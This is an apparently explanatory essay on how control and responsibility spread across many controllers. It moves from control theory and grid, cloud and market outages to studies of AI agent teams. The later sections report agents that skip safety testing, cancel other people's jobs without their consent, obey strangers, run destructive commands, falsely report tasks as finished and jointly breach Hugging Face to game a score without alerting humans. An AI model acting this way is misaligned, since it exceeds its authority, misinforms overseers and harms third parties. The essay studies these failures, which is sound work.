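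Even with perfect information, control requires enough authority. Suppose a deviation doubles at each step before the correction *u* is applied, and *u* cannot exceed 8 in either direction. A deviation of 4 can be removed in one step, and a deviation of 7 can be reduced to 6, then 4, then 0. At 8, the largest correction only keeps the deviation from growing. A deviation of 16 grows to 24, then 40, then 72, even with the largest correction at every step. A deviation of 3 is easy to remove at once, but if nobody acts for two steps, it grows to 12 and can no longer be brought back to 0.

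This part of the example reflects a general result. Saberi, Stoorvogel and Sannuti, in *Decentralized control with input saturation*, study linear systems that change continuously and have corrections of limited size. If a deviation grows exponentially when left alone, no controller can bring it back once it starts above a certain size. That size is the largest effect the corrections can have, divided by the deviation's growth rate.

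Finally, suppose that two components both see *x* immediately, and each applies −2*x*. The total correction is −4*x*, so the next deviation is −2*x*, and the deviation keeps doubling in size and changing sign at each step. Either component's correction would have worked alone. Each component can predict the deviation but not what the other will do. If each knew the other was there, they could split the correction by applying −*x* each.

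### When local controllers are enough

*On the stabilization of decentralized control systems* (Wang and Davison, 1973) shows when several controllers, each with only part of the information, can stabilise a linear system. The answer depends on the system's modes, patterns of behaviour that each grow or shrink at their own rate. A mode is fixed if it stays the same whatever constants the controllers multiply their own readings by. Controllers with memory cannot change a fixed mode either. The controllers can therefore stabilise the system if and only if every fixed mode dies away by itself. When one component measures *x* and another acts, the doubling of *x* is a fixed mode.

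Alavian and Rotkowitz (2017), in *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures*, point out that the original paper proved only the first steps of this result and claimed that the rest followed. They supplied the missing argument and extended the result to any arrangement of which controllers receive which measurements. The theorem still covers only linear systems whose controllers follow linear rules that do not change over time. As Saberi and colleagues note, nonlinear or time-varying rules can shift some modes that count as fixed. Such rules could not stabilize the split toy system, where no information ever reaches the component that acts. The theorem also covers only whether deviations eventually die away, and a power grid may fail or a patient may die before they do.

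Controllers with no direct link can sometimes communicate through the system itself, much as two people carrying a sofa round a corner can feel each other's pushes. *Network Coding meets Decentralized Control*, by Park and Sahai, gives an example in which one controller sees two growing deviations that only another controller can correct. The first controller can pass on what it knows by disturbing two other quantities that the second one sees. If one of those two quantities is removed, the channel can't carry enough information and the growing deviations become a fixed mode. Two departments may therefore be able to coordinate even if the organisation chart shows no line between them.

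Finding the best rules for separate controllers is much harder than finding rules that work. In 1968 the engineer Hans Witsenhausen described a problem with two controllers acting in turn, linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and penalties that grow with the square of the error. If a single controller with full memory took both actions, the best rule would be linear, but when the second controller has no access to the first one's measurements, some nonlinear rules beat every linear one. In some other linear systems, separate controllers need more and more memory to get closer to the best possible worst-case performance.

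In a related result from computer science, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in 2000 that planning for just two agents with different partial views of the same situation is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means no method can solve every such problem efficiently, whereas efficient methods exist for a single planner who sees everything. These results do not on their own show that a system with many controllers is out of control, since drivers share a road every day without calculating the best joint policy.

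### Enough responses, and a good enough model

In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a more general account of authority, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a clinic faces nine kinds of emergency and has three responses. Suppose also that each response leads to a different outcome for each kind of emergency. However well the staff choose, they must use at least one response for three or more kinds, so at least three different outcomes will occur. To guarantee the same good outcome every time, the clinic would need nine responses.

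Because of the condition about different outcomes, the clinic needs fewer responses if one drug works equally well in four of the emergencies. Ashby's law concerns the number of responses, not their strength. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to strength and speed. A heating system lacks variety in this extended sense if it is too weak for a blizzard or measures the temperature only once a year. A powerful heating system also lacks variety if somebody has set it never to run at full power, because only the capacity that a system will actually use counts.

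In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant also published a proof that, among the regulators that keep outcomes as uniform as possible, the simplest ones always respond to a given state of the system in the same way. Their slogan, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", is stronger than this result. A "model" here is just a mapping from states to responses, so the rule *u* = −2*x* is a model, although a component can follow it without predicting anything.

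The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has criticised the theorem on these grounds and proposed a stronger version. In his version, a regulator must store what it observes before it learns which goal it will serve, so it has to keep everything its observations imply about the system. Chin and colleagues cite the original theorem to argue that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment to judge the effects of its actions. The toy system only partly supports their conclusion, because multiplying by −2 is enough when reports are timely, and a component needs to know how the system works only when they are late.

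### Whose goals?

The toy system has one undisputed goal, which is to bring *x* to zero. Chin and colleagues, however, count setting goals as part of control. On their definition, someone is in control if they can set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, or a lottery win, because buying a ticket does not reliably produce one.

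They identify four aspects of control, which they illustrate with a parcel delivery company. The company must be able to set and change goals, for example when bad weather closes a road. It needs a control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and senses the result. It needs enough variety in its responses to cope with whatever gets in its way. Its drivers' goals must also be sufficiently aligned with the company's, and with one another, wherever they affect deliveries. The control loop includes state and prediction, and variety roughly corresponds to authority. Alignment is new, and it conflicts with variety because strict rules keep drivers aligned with the company but leave them fewer ways around a closed road.

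In this framework, control is relative to a goal. The hospital in the triage example controlled the number of alarms its nurses had to answer, but not how long patients with misleadingly low scores waited. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so the definition does not specify how many such patients a hospital may miss and still count as in control.

People can lose control of a system without a machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive large amounts of fake AI-generated evidence. The programs create more disturbances than court staff can handle, but they do not control the courts.

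### Are some accidents inevitable?

After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He classified systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they result from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

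Perrow also argued that complex interactions require giving people on the spot the authority to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires quick, prescribed responses under central direction. He thought no organisation could do both well, and he recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons while tolerating and improving systems such as chemical plants and air traffic.

Leveson accepts that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that are working properly, but she denies that this makes them inevitable. In a 2009 paper with three colleagues, she objected that Perrow pays too much attention to redundancy as a safety measure. He is right that backup equipment adds complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the connections between parts.

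Her alternative treats safety as a control problem. Her method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow from omitting it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applying it for too long or too short a time.
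4. Work out how each of these could happen, for example because a controller's picture of the process is out of date.

In the triage case, one hazard is that nobody examines a dangerously ill patient. The manager controls staffing, and her feedback is the number of alarms. She would soon learn that a shift had too many alarms to answer, but she does not hear about patients who scored below 70 and turned out to be very ill. The analysis can reveal this missing feedback before anyone is hurt.

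Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt the method to AI. They list ways AI could cause each part of a control loop to fail (the controller's rules, its model of the process, the process itself, the sensors, the actuators and the delays). Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. But they consider only a simple loop, and say their work does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or no single controller. The method is therefore least developed for the systems where responsibility is hardest to assign. It could still help with them, because a diagram of the control structure would show hazards that nobody has the feedback or the power to prevent.

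The dispute between Perrow and Leveson is hard to settle with evidence. A long period without accidents does not refute Perrow, since he expects them to be rare. After an accident, Leveson's followers can nearly always find a constraint that somebody should have imposed, but hindsight makes that easy. In practice, it matters whether people could have found the missing constraint beforehand and whether anyone could still have intervened once things began to go wrong.

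### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage to other companies. Shortly before midnight on 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in northern Virginia, and many other services failed with it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces the failure to the programs that update the database's entries in the Domain Name System, which computers use to look up internet addresses. One program, the Planner, draws up plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the service can keep running if one copy fails.

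Before it starts, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night, while one unusually slow Enactor worked through its list, another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service and left the records in a state no Enactor could repair.

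Both Enactors had the authority to change the live records, but the slow one had outdated information about their state, and neither could predict what the other would do next. They resemble the two components that each apply a full correction. The flaw also supports Perrow's point about redundancy, since AWS runs several Enactors for safety and the accident could not have happened with only one.

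The engineers had better information and wider authority. They identified the source of the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, although they first had to repair some of their own tools, which the failure had also disabled.

Fixing the original fault did not return the whole system to normal. A physical server at AWS can accept new work only if it has a current lease from a management program, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them, but there were so many that renewals timed out before finishing, and each retry added to the queue. This is like a deviation above 8 in the toy system, where the largest correction cannot keep up. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, the engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines running the program,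 which emptied its queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

Another automatic program later made the disruption worse. It tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, wrongly marked healthy equipment as failed, and kept taking it out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am. According to AWS, the disruption ended at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began.

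AWS calls the original flaw latent, so presumably nobody had foreseen it. The engineers could make up for poor prediction because AWS owned all these programs and they had time to experiment. They could switch programs off or slow them down, and observe the effect before trying something else. AWS afterwards disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

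No single organisation had that much authority over the electricity grid of Spain and Portugal, which collapsed at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated. Their findings, which ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents, describe the worst blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage. (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.)

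Voltage tends to rise when power lines carry little load. Operators hold it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, which moves back and forth between the equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. If their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how the collapse began. In the half hour before it, power on the European grid twice began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage in Spain. Soon after 12:32, output from large renewable plants fell by about 500 megawatts and the voltage climbed further. Safety equipment then began to disconnect plants:

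| Time | Place | Generation lost (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Several provinces | 928 |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Most of the disconnections protected individual plants from damage but endangered the grid. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

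Nobody had complete information about the grid's state. Operators could see voltages on the main network, but pv magazine reports that they had no real-time measure of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied. They also had little data on rooftop solar panels, many of which switched off as the voltage rose. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that, even afterwards, it could not establish why some plants had disconnected, because their owners had no fault records.

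The grid had means of controlling voltage, but they were too slow or did not work as intended. It had reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. Staff had to reconnect them by hand and did not have time. Several conventional power stations also failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Even plants that complied with the rules offered little protection, because Spain let voltages rise to 435 kilovolts and some generators could disconnect at that level.

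People also failed to predict how the grid would behave. Automatic emergency plans disconnected customers as designed, but they mainly addressed shortages of generation, which lower the grid's frequency, and could not stop a cascade that began with high voltage. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also showed that a popular suggestion, adding heavy spinning generators whose inertia resists changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe.

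The operators probably could not have saved the grid in the last minute, but that morning the blackout was still avoidable. More reactors, automatic switches or wider safety margins would have given them a chance, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says that the technology for the panel's recommendations already exists. As with the epileptic driver, whether anyone could have redirected a system depends on how far back one looks.

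The panel expressly declined to assign liability. But *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the government found failures of planning and too little capacity for voltage control, and pointed to the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that the power stations it had scheduled were sufficient, including for voltage control. Both claims may be partly true if the scheduled stations should have been sufficient but did not provide the voltage control expected of them. The operator would then have had formal authority over a resource it could not rely on and, lacking a real-time measure of the shortfall, could not easily have noticed it.

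Recovering control took much longer than losing it. Crews restarted some power stations without outside electricity and built small working grids around them, while France and Morocco supplied power. Several of these local restarts failed, and crews had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring areas. Portugal's grid was fully working again shortly after midnight, and Spain's by about 4 am.

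### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets can get out of control within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later reported that a fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders then passed many of the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The exact causes remain disputed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

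Each trading firm knew its own position and could stop its own trading, but none could see how much of the activity was the same contracts changing hands. The futures exchange had authority over its whole market, and its software paused trading for five seconds when it detected that pending orders would push the price beyond a set range. The price then steadied and began to recover. The pause did not require knowing who was selling or why. But it covered only one market, and for several more minutes some shares elsewhere traded for as little as one cent. Regulators have since extended such circuit breakers.

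AWS also regained control by stopping or slowing parts of its system, and Spain and Portugal had to restart their power grid after it shut down by itself. Whether stopping a system is a good remedy depends on how long it can safely stay stopped. A market can close for five seconds with almost no harm, but some parts of Spain had no power for 16 hours. If a hospital switched off its triage software, patients would keep arriving, and someone would have to be ready to sort them by hand.

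## Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

A component can have all the information and authority it needs to act and still do nothing because it leaves the job to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played a recording of what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the recording ended, 85 per cent of the students who thought they alone could hear it went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it too.

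The formal work on voting and missile launches uses "diffusion of responsibility" in a different sense from psychology. Naumov and Tao call responsibility diffuse whenever several agents could each have prevented an outcome. The psychological sense depends on how someone's behaviour in a group differs from what the same person would do alone. Suppose eight people in an office hear a fire alarm and none of them calls the fire brigade. Responsibility is diffuse in the formal sense because any of them could have called, but it is diffuse in the psychological sense only if at least one of them would have called if alone. The formal kind can be worked out from the rules about who can do what, but an experiment is needed to find the psychological kind.

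Companies now give work to teams of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Researchers have begun to test whether these teams neglect things that a single agent would handle.

### Nine agents build a sepsis classifier

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

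No program can both catch 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test set has 100 patients, of whom 28 have sepsis. Meeting the first goal means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 people, so it misses at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

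In one arrangement, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a coder agent. All nine agents ran on the same model. The coders shared a folder of files but could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program detected.

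With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not always make worse teams. In another task, agents had to build a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. Teams using Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, and most of the other models had smaller gaps. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing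 one agent, or by testing the same team on a different job.

### What the teams left undone

To find out why the sepsis teams did worse, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every agent's transcript and answer yes-or-no questions. Had any agent run the complete program on real patient records? Had any agent seen the program fail patients? If so, did an agent try to fix the problem, pass it to someone else, or argue that the problem needed no fixing? The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation from the transcript.

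With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, even though a test by any one of the nine agents counted, which gave teams more chances to pass. Teams also noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours account for. They calculated how far each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged over the five models, then repeated the calculation while holding constant whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. If those behaviours explain an improvement, the improvement should shrink towards zero in the second calculation.

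| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team (points) | Gain left with behaviours held constant (points) | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The single agent's advantage nearly disappears once the analysis adjusts for testing, noticing and fixing. This fits the idea that teams do worse because no agent in them looks after the whole program, but it does not prove it. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the gains in the first column are effects of the arrangements. But because they did not assign the behaviours, something else could explain the link between testing and better programs. For example, a manager's clear plan might have led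 to more testing and separately improved the program.

The annotating model also received each program's final score before the transcripts. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the score, but the score could still have influenced its answers and made the link look stronger. On the news task, the same behaviours account for only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, a share that is not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good candidate explanation for the sepsis results but a weak one for the news results.

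### Why one safety lead worked better than eight

The sepsis results have a simpler explanation. A single agent's job covers the whole program, whereas each coder's job covered one module. A coder that tests only its own module is following instructions, much as the nurse in the triage example followed the list. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since agents that ignore their limits can cause harm too. On this view, the fault lies in a plan that assigned nobody to check the whole program.

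But the missing instruction was not the only problem, because supplying it did not reliably close the gap. In one version, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it found, whichever module the problem came from. Giving the same job to a single coder, with permission to change any file, worked much better. One would expect this difference from the bystander experiment, because when everyone shares a duty, each can easily leave it to someone else.

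Several other obvious measures were also unreliable. Requiring reviewers to approve each module did not close the gap, whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager. Neither asking the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system nor requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager helped enough. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

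The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. With every model, it brought teams on the sepsis task back to about the level of a single agent. The lead made it more likely that someone would test the program and repair it. The document hardly affected testing but seems to have made coders more cautious when writing their own modules, which would explain why the behaviours in the table account for so little of its benefit.

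The safety lead could learn the system's present state by running the complete program and change that state by editing any file, which are two of the abilities that steering requires. A coder who was responsible for safety in name but could edit only one module would have been closer to the people Nguyen and colleagues describe, who are formally responsible but lack authority.

The single agent's compromise may not be the right target. A program can catch every sepsis case by treating almost everybody, and 31 per cent of the runs in the analysis caught every case. A hospital with a fixed budget might prefer a program that treats fewer people. The researchers deliberately built the conflict between safety and cost into the tasks, so the results may not apply to work in which the two rarely conflict. They also tested models from only one developer.

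In these experiments, "responsibility" means a duty, not blame. If a company used such a team to build a real sepsis program and patients died, the people to question would be those who set up the team. These results weaken the excuse that nobody knew a team of well-behaved agents might skip a test that one agent would have run, especially since appointing a safety lead takes only a few lines of instructions.

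### Agents that serve different people

The nine agents on the sepsis task all worked for the same client, but agents that belong to different people increasingly have to share something, such as a calendar or a computing budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each person has their own agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models per setting.

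In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In another, software developers share the machines that check their code before a release. In a third, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, and an agent can fit one in only by moving a routine appointment. The results for two of Anthropic's models follow.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
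|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic (% of urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked) | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

The agents in these teams could message one another. In the fourth setting, agents arranged a shared food order or holiday booking, and one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

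The computing budget produced something very like the bystander effect. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5's agents acted at some point during the task, compared with only 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline. But adding an agent whose only job was to direct the others improved the results at every team size. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when this lead agent was also told to rank jobs by value.

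Some agents took the initiative. Those running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their agreement about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher because an agent was setting priorities, though the people whose jobs were cancelled may have objected. Paliskara and colleagues used a model to judge whether people had agreed, and did not check its judgements against those of human readers.

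The clinic results are the most relevant to the triage example. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived in several separate calls. When Opus 5's teams failed to book these patients in time, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases, and in 57 per cent the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. That agent usually offered an appointment on a later day, although the team had the authority to move someone else's appointment instead.

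More communication did not always help. Opus 5's clinic teams did better when they relied on shared patient notes without direct messages than when they had direct messages. In the food and holiday scenarios, the request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before the message arrived. Preventing agents from checking out while they had unread messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 per cent.

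In the clinic, plain instructions were enough. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's teams succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, which was better than a coordinator without those instructions. The remedies differ between settings, but they all require someone who can set rules for every agent, and there may be no such person when agents of unrelated owners meet on a public website.

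### Six agents in daily use

The experiments so far took place in simulated workplaces. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, storage and control of a virtual computer, and let them run for two weeks. The agents used OpenClaw, the same software as the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. Twenty researchers interacted with them as owners or strangers, and many tried to make them misbehave.

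The researchers describe eleven cases in which they succeeded. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent that had to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. An owner who relied on those reports would have been misinformed about the state of the system and so less able to correct it.

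Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Their cases do not show how often such weaknesses occur, and the study did not compare teams with single agents, so it provides little evidence about diffusion of responsibility. People also started most of the agents' actions. Some attacks failed, and in one case agents warned each other about a suspicious request, the kind of mutual checking that the sepsis teams lacked.

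### Looking for the agent at fault

When a team of agents fails, its owner will want to know which agent went wrong, a problem researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of records of failed tasks from 127 systems of agents. Human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and the researchers tested whether language models could identify both. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. The models tested are now several generations old, so current ones can probably do better.

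The annotators looked for a "decisive error", a step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and chose the earliest if there were several. Some failures have no such step, so even a better model could not find one. If one agent books a flight for the wrong day and another books a hotel in the wrong city, correcting either mistake alone would not save the trip, so neither is decisive. The legal test that Porter and colleagues recommend handles this case better, because it counts both mistakes as causes.

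Other failures can be traced to any of several acts or omissions. In the sepsis teams, any of the eight coders could have tested the whole program and repaired it. The earliest candidate is the manager's plan, which assigned that job to nobody, but choosing the earliest is a convention and does not show that the plan mattered more than what came later. A test that no agent ran also does not appear as a step in the record.

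A team of AI agents can fail even when no agent did anything wrong. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that must each choose between two services, A and B. A can complete six jobs and B can complete two, but the agents do not know this. They all see the same record of a recent success at A, and they cannot see one another's choices. If all nine choose A, six jobs succeed, three fail and B goes unused. Two of the agents should have chosen B, but nothing distinguishes those two from the other seven. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 0.81, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. The failure results from how the agents choose, which the system's designer could change.

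An owner might also ask the agents themselves who was to blame. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating their answers with caution. In the study, pairs of agents played a game in which the partners' combined choice determined how much they won and how much they risked. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. Like people, the agents claimed more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. People with a stronger bias also gave less weight to their partner's interests when choosing, but among the agents this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's statements about responsibility were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. The study used a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, which is much weaker than current models.

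### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents did serious harm outside a laboratory. OpenAI was running a test of hacking skills in which tens of thousands of agents worked on separate tasks. They were supposed to have no contact with one another, but many found a way to exchange messages. Some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The test's designers had accidentally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.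 These agents were looking for another way to get a passing score, and most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

The group organised itself without an official leader. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents developed conventions for claiming tasks, asking others to wait and vetoing plans. Some agents ruined their own chances of success to get information for the others.

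Many agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task, yet this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few instead raised their concerns on the board, as if it were the proper authority.

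The reasoning about peers sounds like diffusion of responsibility, but the investigation cannot establish that, because it did not compare these agents with similar ones working alone. A lone agent with an impossible task might also have cheated and kept quiet. Unlike the bystanders in the intercom experiment, who held back, these agents were eager to help each other.

The incident also adds a condition to the lesson about safety leads. A lead helps only if its job is to keep the system safe, and no agent on the board had that job. Coordination made this group more dangerous because its coordinators were looking for a way to cheat. Agents could restrain one another when they chose to. When one asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first complied. But no agent used a veto to stop the attack as a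 whole.

OpenAI's staff had the authority to end the test, and they had received a warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own test until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

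Hugging Face could shut intruders out of its own systems, and did so on 13 July, but it could not switch off OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had the power to stop them but did not know what they were doing while the attack was under way. This resembles the toy system in which one component sees the deviation and another makes the corrections. A report from one company to the other could have connected knowledge of the attack with the power to stop the agents.

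Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them, but they do not know which one. The attack then lost most of its force, apparently without anyone having decided to stop it.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. To read them, they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that these assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

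The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the decision of 27 June has no independent explanation. Ending the test that day would have required no new technology, but the staff would have needed to foresee what the agents might do next. It is hard to say from the published facts whether they should have foreseen it. If they should have, the failure was in human judgement, and the people who made the decision, or those who trained them to make it, can be held responsible.

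## The argument that powerful composite systems become ungovernable

OpenAI could have ended its hacking test on 27 June because one company ran all the agents in it. Some AI safety researchers worry about composite systems that nobody could switch off in that way. The behaviour of a composite system arises from many components acting on one another, as in an economy where AI does most of the work. Such a system is ungovernable if no component can redirect it and no group of components can act together in time to do so.

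Several researchers defend parts of the argument, which has four premises:

1. Redirecting a system requires knowledge of its present state, authority to change it and the ability to predict what a change will do. One party must have all three, or several parties must combine them in time.
2. As AI systems multiply and speed up, more and more parties each hold only a part of this knowledge, authority and predictive ability.
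3. Competition, secrecy and the lack of anyone responsible for the whole stop these parties from combining what they have.
4. The system is so powerful and self-sustaining that nobody outside it can correct it.

The argument concludes that such a system could do irreversible harm even if no component is malicious or broken. Its premises concern whether anyone could stop the harm, and do not imply that harm will happen. For example, nobody can redirect the English language, yet it changes without hurting anyone. Expecting a catastrophe also requires a reason to think the system will drift towards harm, and versions of the argument differ mainly in that reason.

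### Processes that continue whoever takes part

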